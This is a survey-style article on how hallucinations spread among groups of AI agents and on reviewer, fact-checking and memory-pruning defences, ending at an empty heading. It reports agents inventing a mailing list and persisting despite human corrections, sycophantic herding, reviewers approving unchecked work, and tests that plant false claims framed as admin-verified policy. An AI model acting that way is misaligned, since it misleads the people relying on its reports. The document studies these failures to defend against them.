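# Verifier agents, retrieval grounding and memory pruning against the spread of errors among AI agents

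## How errors pass between agents and where they can be stopped

An AI agent is a large language model that works on a task over several steps, with instructions, tools such as a web browser, and often a memory that outlasts a single session. Developers run agents in groups that range from a pipeline of four that plan, write, test and review a program to simulated societies of thousands. Agents in a group read one another's output, which lets them build on each other's findings but can also spread mistakes. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state as fact something that is false or that the evidence in their input does not support. Other agents in the group can then treat the hallucination as fact and base their own work on it.

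Researchers have tried many ways to limit the spread of errors between agents, including agents that review or fact-check the work of others, retrieval of outside sources, confidence labels, records of where each claim came from, and deletion of old memories. These measures act at different points, and telling them apart requires being somewhat precise about what is spreading.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the atomic claim as their unit, meaning the smallest statement that someone could check on its own. "The script needs version 2 of the library and runs on Linux" contains two atomic claims. An atomic claim may contradict the facts, meaning the known answer, a verified tool result or whatever else serves as the reference for the task. It may also be unfaithful to the evidence, as when an agent writes "according to the logs" about something the logs don't contain.

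The paper counts an agent as having adopted a falsehood if its output asserts the falsehood or its conclusion would fail without it. For example, an agent that installs the wrong version of a library because of a false requirement has adopted that requirement, even if it never writes down the version number. Quoting the requirement in order to reject it does not count as adoption. A group reaches false consensus when the share of agents that have adopted the falsehood stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds.

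### Messages, shared documents and stored memories

Errors pass between agents most plainly through messages, because the text one agent writes enters another's prompt and can influence its next output. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) observed this influence in a very simple setting in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*. They placed ten agents on an empty 50-by-50 grid, with no task and no assigned personalities. All ten ran Meta's small Llama 2 7B model. At each of 100 steps, each agent sent a message to any agent within five squares, rewrote a summary of its situation using its old summary and the incoming messages, and chose a move.

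At step 4, one agent mentioned "a nearby cave system" that might offer shelter, though there was no cave. Agents first mentioned a hidden treasure at step 10, oddly arranged trees at step 16 and a hill at step 19. Mentions of the cave and the hill circulated in one cluster of neighbouring agents, while mentions of the treasure and the trees circulated in another. By step 100, the stored summary of the agent that had first mentioned the treasure described a group of ten allied to find it.

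The evidence that the agents passed the treasure story to one another is a little thin. Takata and colleagues tracked where words appeared, which doesn't establish that agents adopted the idea, and ten copies of one model with nearly the same prompt could well invent the same treasure independently. The researchers did find more hallucinations in total when they let messages travel further, which suggests that communication played some part.

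Unlike a message, a shared document can reach another agent without being sent. An agent may find it later, often without the conversation that would show how it was written. The best-known case comes from the AI Village, a public project of the research initiative AI Digest that gives frontier models a computer each and a common goal. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* lists group chat, email and Google Docs as the project's means of communication, alongside the agents' memory files.

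In the spring of 2025, four Village agents were organising a live reading of *Resonance*, a story they had written. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person mailing list and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet misread this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents spent four days trying to recover the list, although several humans repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. It is unclear from the recap how much of this was due to the file and how much to the chat. Errors can also spread through a shared store much faster and among more agents. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that false proofs spread through a common library among 100 Google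 DeepMind agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that the group wrongly marked 34 problems as solved within 27 minutes.

Errors spread most slowly through stored memory, but they may also be hardest to remove there. A language model retains nothing between sessions unless the surrounding software saves it, so developers give agents a memory store of notes or records that the software adds to later prompts. The Village agents write their own notes. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* quotes an organiser's message to them about sign-up responses they wrongly thought they had received and lost: "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". An agent that has recorded a false claim starts its next session with that claim in its notes. By then it matters little where the claim came from. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) similarly finds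 that honest agents may keep relaying false evidence after the deceiver has left.

*What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, by Tekofsky, says the phantom list took up more than eight hours of every agent's time and attributes its spread to sycophantic agreement. The project removed o3 after months of similar trouble, and Tekofsky describes the models of late 2025 as more truthful. Tekofsky also calls the Village an existence proof and not a controlled experiment, which seems right because it had one instance of each model, with one history.

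Newer models still show this pattern. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by an outside viewer, floomf2653, traces a case from August 2026 through the Village's time-stamped recordings. Claude Opus 4.5 came across messages it had sent the day before, failed to recognise them, and concluded that someone might have hacked or impersonated it. Another agent, GLM-5.2, accepted the claim because the supposed impersonation fitted a numbered pattern under which it had been logging suspected manipulation. The claim ended up in a draft article that three of the agents wrote together. This is one viewer's reconstruction, and its explanations of the agents' behaviour are partly guesswork, but the error took the familiar route from a message to a shared document.

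### When an error grows

Xie and colleagues use a small model with three quantities to describe how a single falsehood spreads through a group in rounds.

- **b** is the chance that an agent which has adopted the error gets a given reader to adopt it in one round.
- **r** is the recovery rate, the fraction of an agent's probability of holding the error that disappears each round, whether through self-correction, an outside check or plain forgetting.
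- **L** summarises who reads whom. Write a table of zeros and ones with a row and a column for each agent, and put a 1 wherever the row's agent reads the column's agent. L is the largest eigenvalue of that matrix: roughly, the factor by which exposure multiplies each time the error goes round the group. Where every agent reads the same number of others, L is simply that number.

If s is the probability that an agent currently holds the error, its probability in the next round is

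(1 − r) × s + (1 − s) × [1 − the product of (1 − b × s′) over all agents it reads],

where s′ is the corresponding probability for each of those agents. The left-hand part is the error that persists. The bracket is the chance that at least one of the agents it reads passes the error on, and it counts only to the extent that the reader does not hold the error yet. While the error is still rare, the bracket is close to b times the sum of the s′ values, and the whole group's exposure then multiplies each round by about 1 − r + bL. That factor exceeds 1, and the error grows at first, when

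bL > r.

When five agents all read each other, each reads four others, so L = 4. Xie and colleagues fitted b = 0.37 and r = 0.025 for this arrangement, which gives bL = 1.48, about sixty times r. If one agent starts with the error, the expected share of adopters under the full formula is 20% at first, then 49%, 78% and 92% over the next three rounds.

To stop that growth by reducing transmission alone, b would have to fall below 0.025 / 4 = 0.00625, or about one successful transfer in 160 chances. Increasing recovery alone could not stop it, because r would have to exceed 1.48 and cannot go above 1. Changing both could work. If b fell to 0.05, for example, r would need to exceed 0.2, meaning that more than a fifth of the adopters dropped the error in each round.

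The condition alone does not determine whether errors will be contained in a real system, for two reasons. First, tasks end, so a measure that only slows an error may be enough. The claim-record defence in the same paper held errors to a small share of agents over short runs without bringing bL below r. Second, the condition concerns errors that circulate. In a one-way chain, no message returns to an earlier agent, so L is 0, yet an error can still pass from the first agent to the last in a single pass.

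The fitted values for four arrangements of five agents show both points. Xie and colleagues ran each arrangement 20 times, for five rounds.

| Who reads whom | L | Fitted b | Fitted r | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hub and four workers, both ways | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some return links | 0 to 1.7, depending on the links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
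| Every agent reads every other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The recovery rates are less alarming than they look, because these runs spread a random codeword with no meaning. An agent counted as infected once its output contained the string, so the runs measured copying. An agent has no reason to retract a string that asserts nothing, so one would expect a recovery rate near zero.

Better evidence comes from logs of runs in which the researchers injected actual false instructions. In these runs, the fitted r was again between 0 and 0.02 in all six frameworks, although the curves matched the data less closely. A separate pair of fits gave 0.08 and 0.10, with bL still above 0.7. So the low recovery does not seem to be an artefact of the codeword, at least over runs this short.

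### What happened in six frameworks

In the same paper, Xie and colleagues tested six widely used software frameworks for building agent groups, with three or four agents in each. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the instructions of the first agent to act, then counted how many agents adopted it. In five frameworks (MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL), every agent did in every run. In LangChain, a one-way chain, an average of 89% did. Some of these groups included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but it did not stop the spread. The paper does not name the language model behind the agents, so it is hard to say how far these figures apply to current models.

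The test was hard, though, because the notice was in an agent's own system-level instructions, which models generally follow, and a reviewer cannot refute an outdated notice by reading carefully.

When the researchers instead slipped a false claim into the ordinary flow of messages, its effect depended heavily on its wording. A plainly stated claim corrupted the final result in few or no runs in most settings, though the rate reached 47% in MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics problems. The same kind of claim succeeded in at least 85% of runs when it was framed as company policy or as something an administrator had verified, except in CrewAI, where the figure was between 32% and 52%. In the model's terms, b depends on the claim and its presentation as much as on the agents. A language model's own hallucinations are usually worded like the rest of its output, without a false claim of approval,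 and neither result measures exactly how readily they spread.

How far an error spread also depended on where it started. CrewAI and LangGraph both run a manager or supervisor that hands out work to the other agents and collects the results. An error planted in that hub reached all the agents, while one planted in a single worker reached 16% of them in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph, because a worker's error spreads only if the hub takes it up first. The hub is therefore the most damaging place for a mistake and an efficient place for a check.

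Later corrections also leave more contaminated work to find and redo. In a test of when to intervene, a correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and one at step 6 came after 3.9. This mostly shows that contaminated work accumulates the longer one waits, which is nearly true by definition, although Xie and colleagues interpret it as growing resistance to correction.

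### What each measure changes

The model is too simple to predict what a given safeguard will achieve, but it does help to sort the safeguards.

Some defenses lower b by reducing transmission. These include a reviewer or fact-checking agent that reads a message before the next agent sees it, a rule that claims must rest on a retrieved source, and a confidence label that makes the receiving agent more careful. Cutting links between agents would act on L instead. Xie and colleagues don't change the links because they argue that rewiring a group changes what its roles mean and that few frameworks let an add-on do it.

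A stronger model may also lower b without any added safeguard. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which a listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener, but it could detect the lies because the reports overlapped. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Anthropic's Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while that of its Sonnet models fell to 62%.

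Lowering b can also stop true claims from spreading, because agents pass them on in the same way. In a second Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, and the decisive facts were scattered among individual members. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An agent that discounts whatever the others tell it would resist the lying scout but do even worse here. A useful check has to identify false claims and lower transmission for those in particular.

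Other measures increase recovery (r). They include corrections sent after a claim has spread and rollback, which withdraws a message or returns it to its writer when a claim in it turns out to be false. The fitted values suggest a lot of room for improvement, since agents left to themselves rarely dropped false claims. But in the Village, the search for the mailing list went on for days even though organisers and visitors gave clear corrections more than once.

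One likely reason is storage, which has no separate term in the equations. An agent may accept a correction in today's conversation and then read the old claim in its notes tomorrow, or open a file whose name still implies that the list exists. In effect, the store reinfects the agent, even if no other agent still holds the error. Filtering what goes into memory, deleting records that have led to bad results and letting old ones expire all reduce this risk, and they are the only measures here that can act on an error after the conversation that produced it has ended.

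## Reviewer agents that judge without outside evidence

The simplest way to lower b, the chance that an error passes from one agent to the next, is to have another agent read the message first. A reviewer agent does this using only the text it is given and what its model learned in training, without searching the web or opening the documents behind a claim. This makes a reviewer easy to add to almost any group of agents, but limits which errors it can find.

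### The review loop

In a review loop, a writer agent produces a draft. The reviewer reads it alongside the original task and writes a critique, ideally naming the claims it doubts and explaining why. The writer then revises the draft and sends it back to the reviewer. The software also needs a rule for when to stop, such as after a fixed number of rounds, when the reviewer approves, or when a revision changes nothing. A fixed number of rounds limits the computation but may end the loop before a correction is finished. Waiting for approval avoids that, but a careless reviewer can end the loop by approving the first draft.

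Developers organise review in different ways. In self-review, one model criticises and rewrites its own draft, so whatever caused a mistake may also keep the model from noticing it. A dedicated critic is a separate agent, often running a different model, that comments on the draft but leaves the rewriting to the draft's author. In a chain of revisers, each agent receives the task and the earlier answers and writes a new version without a separate critique, so it can make the text worse as well as better.

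In a debate, several agents answer the same question separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. After a few rounds, the software usually takes the majority answer. Du and colleagues presented debate in 2024 as a way to improve factuality and reasoning, but the models of that time are now long outdated.

### What a reviewer can tell from the text

Suppose a report says that sales rose from $40 million to $50 million, an increase of 35%. A reviewer can catch this by arithmetic, because the increase is 25%. It can also object if a later page gives the same sales as $60 million, or if the company is far too small to sell that much. But if sales actually rose to $47 million, and the writer put down $50 million and calculated everything else correctly from that figure, nothing in the text would be inconsistent or implausible, and even a very careful reviewer would miss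 the error.

The model's own knowledge helps it catch some plausible errors, such as a wrong date for a famous battle. It helps much less with errors about a company's accounts, this morning's test results or the contents of a log file, which are the kinds of information agents often share.

Reviewers also raise objections that turn out to be wrong, and these are hard to identify without a reference. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used panels of three models to judge AI reviews of astrophysics and machine-learning papers. When one panel decided whether a review had caught an error that the researchers had planted and recorded, its members' verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. The correlation was only 0.32 to 0.58 on another panel, which decided whether other criticisms pointed to real problems, although its members could see the full paper. A writer that accepts every objection will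 therefore sometimes replace a true claim with a false one.

### What three revisers did to an answer

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) followed individual claims through chains of agents in which later agents revised earlier answers. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. Each agent after the first received the question and all earlier answers. The agents had no outside sources, though the researchers scored their answers against a set of verified facts.

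In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, meaning agreement with the verified facts, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Both scores fell in the two-agent chains too, but by less.

An answer can contain less hallucination and still be less accurate, because the two scores measure different things. To calculate the hallucination score, the software splits an answer into atomic claims and gives each claim two marks between 0 and 1.

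One mark comes from comparing the claim with the verified facts. The software converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the fact with the most similar embedding. The claim gets a worse mark if even the closest fact is not very similar, or if the claim resembles a known pattern of hallucination, such as an invented name. The other mark comes from a language model that estimates how likely the claim is to be correct, unsupported, fabricated, contradictory or inconsistent with its context. The score for the whole answer is

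w × (average comparison mark) + (1 − w) × (average model mark),

where w is larger when the claims match the verified facts closely and consistently.

So a score of 0.272 is closer to an average level of suspicion. It does not mean that 27% of the claims were false, and a reviser can lower it without correcting any of them. Suppose an answer has eight true claims that score 0.3 each and two false ones that score 0.9 each. Its average is 0.42, and 80% of its claims are true. If a reviser words the two false claims more cautiously, which brings each down to 0.5, and drops one true claim, the average falls to 0.34, but the share of claims that are true also falls, to 78%.

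The comparison with verified facts may also give a plausible wrong number a good score, because a sentence with one wrong digit is likely to have nearly the same embedding as the correct sentence.

Some of the improvement was real, though. Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims between consecutive answers and classified what happened to each one. The next agent corrected 35% of the claims, weakened 19%, kept 21% as hallucinations, made 7% worse and deleted 11%. Another 4% were true claims that it distorted or needlessly removed. No category covers true claims that stayed true, so these percentages mostly describe claims that were already suspect.

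A more serious problem is that the falling score in the main result may partly reflect differences between the models. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for first agents, and LLaMA's equals the average for third agents, so GPT-5.3 evidently always went first in these chains and LLaMA always third.

Another test, which tried all six possible orders, helps to separate the two effects. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with 0.418 for its first drafts. By that comparison, earlier answers lowered the score by about 0.09, not 0.15. Accuracy stayed at about 0.79 when GPT-5.3 went last, which suggests that much of the lost accuracy came from how LLaMA rewrote answers rather than from review itself.

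Self-review had a smaller effect. When one model revised its own answer, the hallucination score was 0.371, compared with 0.418 for a single unrevised answer. Answers written from retrieved documents were more accurate than those from any of the chains, but had a higher hallucination score than those from the standard three-agent chain.

These results are more encouraging than the near-total adoption that Xie and colleagues saw after planting a false notice. But every agent here was assigned to improve the answer, and the subjects probably appeared often in the models' training data.

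### When reviewers miss the same errors

How much a second reviewer agent helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first.

Suppose 10% of the claims that reach review are false, and each of two reviewers misses 20% of those. If their misses are independent, both miss 4% of the false claims, so 0.4% of all claims are false and get through. If they miss exactly the same claims, the second reviewer adds nothing and 2% get through. In between, with m for the share that each reviewer misses and ρ for the correlation between their misses, the share of false claims that both miss is

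m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

With m = 0.2, missed errors make up about 1.0% of all claims at a correlation of 0.39, and 1.3% at a correlation of 0.56. Researchers measured both correlations among language models in 2026, but they counted all wrong judgments, not only missed errors.

The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer for each of 1,000 items. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. A simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates predicted about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

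A standard formula converts this correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

Nine judges amount to 2.18 effective votes. Adding more would barely help, because at this correlation the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 judges on three similar tasks and found only about two effective votes. However, the human annotators disagreed with each other on many of Kohli's items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

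The figure of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. As a group, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from small open models were far less accurate, but their errors were less correlated, and the group was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

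An earlier paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared more than 350 models. On one benchmark, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The study also used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

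Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that models fail on the same questions mainly because some questions are hard for all of them, rather than because they share blind spots. Across 27,842 items, the median agreement between models was 0.498, but the median correlation was −0.018 once Zinner adjusted for the difficulty of each item. However, this kind of adjustment typically estimates difficulty from the models' own failures, so a misconception that most of them share would look like a hard question.

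Kohli instead measured difficulty by disagreement among the human annotators, and found that it explained at most about a third of the shortfall. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how often the small open models failed, which left the correlation among the stronger models almost unchanged on one dataset and slightly lower on another. So difficulty does not seem to fully explain either result. The false claim passes review whatever the cause, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a different model of similar ability would not help much with a question that is simply hard.

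### What different models add

Choosing a reviewer from another company appears to make its errors only slightly more independent. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, errors correlated at 0.42 between strong models from different companies and at 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 to 7 percentage points. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates and found no detectable difference between same-family pairs and other pairs.

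Mixing models of different ability added more independence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between strong models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six strong ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

But that did not always make the group's verdict more accurate. On one dataset, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models from different companies. On another, where the strong models had much less of an advantage, the mixed group led 71.3% to 68.0%. A weak reviewer may notice something the others missed, but it can also help outvote them when they are right.

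A majority vote among models can discard correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) benchmarked 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

It may therefore be better to investigate a lone objection than to count it as a losing vote. For claims like the $50 million sales figure, checking whether the objection is correct requires evidence from outside the text.

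### When reviewers read each other

The judges in these tests worked separately. Reviewers that can see each other's opinions tend to agree more, which adds to any errors they already share.

Academic peer review offers a realistic test because conferences keep records of what human reviewers said at each stage. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) compares up to eight models from different families with the human reviewers of 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as well as another human's did. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans, and their pooled reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised.

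The shared errors then persisted through the authors' rebuttal, the reviewers' discussion and the final decision. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), a press summary of the study, gives figures for the last stage, in which nine models each decided whether to accept a paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, but on 5.8% when they read human ones. According to Mueller, the researchers tried six remedies, including a more diverse set of models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None restored independent judgment while also improving the scores.

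The human record is not the truth, and AI reviewers may notice things that humans miss. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. The two results are compatible, because one AI review may be very good and seven more may still add little to it.

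Debate makes the influence more direct, since agents read one another's reasoning and then answer again. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested groups of ten copies of the same small model (7 or 8 billion parameters) on difficult mathematics and knowledge questions, with three rounds of debate. Agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, and reading other agents' reasoning led them to abandon up to 70% of initially correct answers. The vote also discarded correct answers that some agent had given. Having each agent correct its own answer alone made better use of computation. The models were small and had no assigned roles, so debate may still help stronger or more varied agents.

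An agent may switch to its peers' answer without being persuaded by it. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents completed a statement alone and then faced peers that all gave a different answer. The researchers searched the internal activity of agents that gave in for the intermediate fact on which the original answer had rested. They still found it in all four models tested, even after hiding the agent's earlier answer so that it could not reread it. A unanimous final round may thus include some agents that were persuaded and others that only went along.

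A running tally of other agents' recommendations can sway an agent's judgment. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), each agent chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend them. Only some agents saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. The study covered 168,480 agents and 13 models, with each population of agents using a single model.

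When agents saw the counts, their recommendations moved away from those of the independent agents. Measured by a standard distance between two distributions, the average shift was about nine times that in an earlier human experiment, or four times when the songs were also listed by popularity. When they were listed this way, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models. The human groups drifted back towards independent preferences in 15 of 16 trials, but the AI groups did not reliably do so.

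Models with higher scores on general benchmarks herded less, and GPT-5's herding was close to the human level. This is only indirect evidence about fact-checking, because songs are a matter of taste and the human participants listened to music instead of reading lyrics. It is still a good reason to collect each reviewer's verdict before showing it the others.

### Approval without checking

A reviewer can also fail without any pressure, by approving work it has not properly examined. The best-known evidence is MAST, a taxonomy of failures in groups of agents that Cemri and colleagues at Berkeley published in 2025. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they developed it from 150 records of agents at work, with help from human experts, and collected more than 1,600 annotated records from seven software frameworks. MAST's 14 types of failure fall into three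 groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result. The last group includes ending a task too early and approving a wrong output.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples from forecasting that fit these categories. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, later agents in a pipeline settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found any substantial evidence. Adding reviewers to that pipeline would not have helped if each of them also accepted the previous stage's work without checking it.

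Polished writing can also win approval. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper that argues against automated peer review, found that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. Xie and colleagues saw a similar effect when they presented a false claim as company policy.

Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), argued that better models alone would not fix all of these failures. Newer evidence is mixed but mostly supports this. Stronger models make fewer errors and are less likely to follow one another, so a group that uses them should pass on fewer false claims. But different strong models often make the same errors, which makes a second one less useful as a check on the first.

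## Fact-checking agents that consult outside sources

A fact-checking agent compares another agent's claims with documents it retrieves from the web, an archive or a company's own files. It could catch the false $50 million sales figure from the earlier example by checking the company's accounts. Its verdict depends on the quality of the documents and how well it reads them.

Most fact-checking agents that consult outside sources follow a procedure that researchers first developed to measure the accuracy of language models. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a long text into claims that each state one fact, then calculates the share that a reference source supports. SAFE (Google DeepMind, 2024) has a language model look up each claim on Google.

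### Checking one sentence

Suppose an agent writes this about an invented company: "Norvik's sales rose from $40 million in 2024 to $50 million in 2025, mainly because it opened a plant in Ohio."

The checker first splits the sentence into four atomic claims: sales were $40 million in 2024, sales were $50 million in 2025, Norvik opened a plant in Ohio, and the plant was the main reason for the increase. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "it" becomes "Norvik". *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the AI summaries in Google's search results, prepares claims this way and also removes duplicates. If the checker drops the year from the second claim, accounts from the wrong year could confirm or refute it. The checker might also overlook the claim about the cause.

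Next, the checker writes a search query for each claim. "Norvik annual report 2025 total sales" is a good query for the second claim. "Norvik $50 million sales" is worse because it favours pages that repeat that number, even if the number is wrong.

The search then returns passages, here from Norvik's annual report and a local newspaper. The checker may get a forecast instead of final results, a passage about a company with a similar name, or a table without the heading that gives its currency.

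The checker now judges whether the passages support each claim, contradict it or leave it unsettled. The annual report lists sales of $40 million and $47 million, so it supports the first claim and contradicts the second. The newspaper confirms that the plant opened. Neither source compares the plant with other causes, so the fourth claim remains unsettled. A careless checker might approve that claim anyway because the newspaper article is about the right plant.

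Judging whether a source supports a claim is hard even for people. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) had human annotators and an automated checker classify 50 sentences by whether and how their sources supported them. Choosing from six labels, the checker matched the annotators' final decision on 76% of the sentences.

Finally, the checker passes the two supported claims, changes $50 million to $47 million and flags the claim about the cause. The correction can create a new error if a later paragraph still mentions a 25% increase, since the true increase is 17.5%. The flag helps only if the next agent takes it into account.

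These errors add up. If each of the five steps went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would go right for only 77% of claims.

### Retrieval for writing and retrieval for checking

Many agents already search the web before they write. The software adds the retrieved passages to the prompt and the model writes from them, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. This gives the model evidence but doesn't check how the model uses it. The model may misread a page, combine two pages incorrectly or add something from its training. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a report in which OpenAI Deep Research credited a paper on database queries to someone named Kulkarni, who had published on the same subject but did not write the cited paper.

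In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to research questions and write reports with citations. They then used software to open each cited page and a language model to judge whether the page supported the sentence citing it. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported the facts only 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini, the lowest scorer, and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest.

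When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models lose track of which fact came from which page.

These figures probably overstate how often the reports were wrong. A sentence failed if the page contradicted it, but also if the page did not mention the fact or the judge was uncertain. The software also applied each citation to the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, which the writer may not always have meant it to cover. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), which supplied some of the questions, tested citation accuracy differently. Its results ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and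 Deep Research Agents* (2026). Models are unlikely to have become that much worse within a year, so much of the difference must come from how the two studies measured support.

A citation does not show that anyone has checked the claim. Checking requires a separate pass after the text is written. A checker can compare the text with the documents the writer used to test whether the writer represented them faithfully. Or it can search for new evidence, which may also reveal that the writer's documents were wrong.

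### MARCH

A checker that reads a fluent answer alongside its sources may be too ready to see agreement between them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, call this confirmation bias and try to prevent it by hiding the answer from the checker. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, presented the work at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, plays three roles under different instructions:

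- The Solver receives a question and a set of retrieved documents, and writes an answer.
- The Proposer reads that answer and turns its claims into short questions, noting the Solver's reply to each.
- The Checker receives the short questions and the documents, but not the Solver's answer or the noted replies, and answers the questions itself.

The software then compares the Checker's replies with the Solver's. Li and colleagues applied this only to numbers, which models often misquote.

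In one example from the paper, the Solver described a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe, and the Proposer wrote five questions about percentages in the description. None of them checked the statements that the disease resists the drug levodopa or that it is linked to eating soursop, because neither statement contained a number. The Solver had also written that 52% to 59% of patients have hallucinations. The Proposer asked for the lower and upper ends of this range, and the Checker confirmed both, although the two figures came from different groups of patients in different documents. Hiding the answer didn't help because the questions assumed that the figures formed one range.

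During training, the model receives a reward of 0 if every number matches and −1 otherwise. The Checker answers each question several times, and the software uses its most common reply. A standard reinforcement-learning method then adjusts the shared model using the Solver's answer and the Checker's replies, which all receive the same reward. Nobody has to supply correct answers. Li and colleagues trained one version on 4,721 biomedical questions and another on 9,000 general questions that required combining several facts.

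| Test | Before training | Biomedical version | General version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with documents (RAGTruth and FaithBench) | 55.2% | 74.9% | 75.2% |
| Support from a long document (FACTS Grounding) | 57.1% | 85.2% | 80.1% |
| Choosing the better of two answers (ContextualJudgeBench) | 29.7% | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| Questions that combine several documents (average of three benchmarks) | 19.3% | 35.7% | 37.8% |

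These are large gains for a small model. A second small model, Qwen3-8B, also improved, from an average of 57% to 68%. The strict reward worked better than one based on the proportion of wrong claims, averaging 61% compared with 55%.

It is less clear that hiding the answer caused the gains, because the researchers did not report a version whose Checker could see the answer. They did vary the reward, the base model and whether the Checker's replies were used in training. Training on the replies added about 6 points on questions that combine several documents, its largest gain. On FACTS Grounding, it added about 4 points with the biomedical data but lowered the score by about 3 with the general data.

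The reward measures agreement rather than truth, so the Solver and the Checker can earn it by making the same mistake, or the Solver can avoid risky claims. Li and colleagues did see the number of questions fall during training, and it fell faster when the Checker was trained too. They largely stopped the decline by telling the Proposer to write at least three questions.

For a group of agents, MARCH is mainly a way to train a more careful writer. The trained model answered the test questions without a separate Checker approving each answer. It learned to follow the documents it was given, so it would probably repeat any errors in them.

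### Runtime monitoring without outside sources

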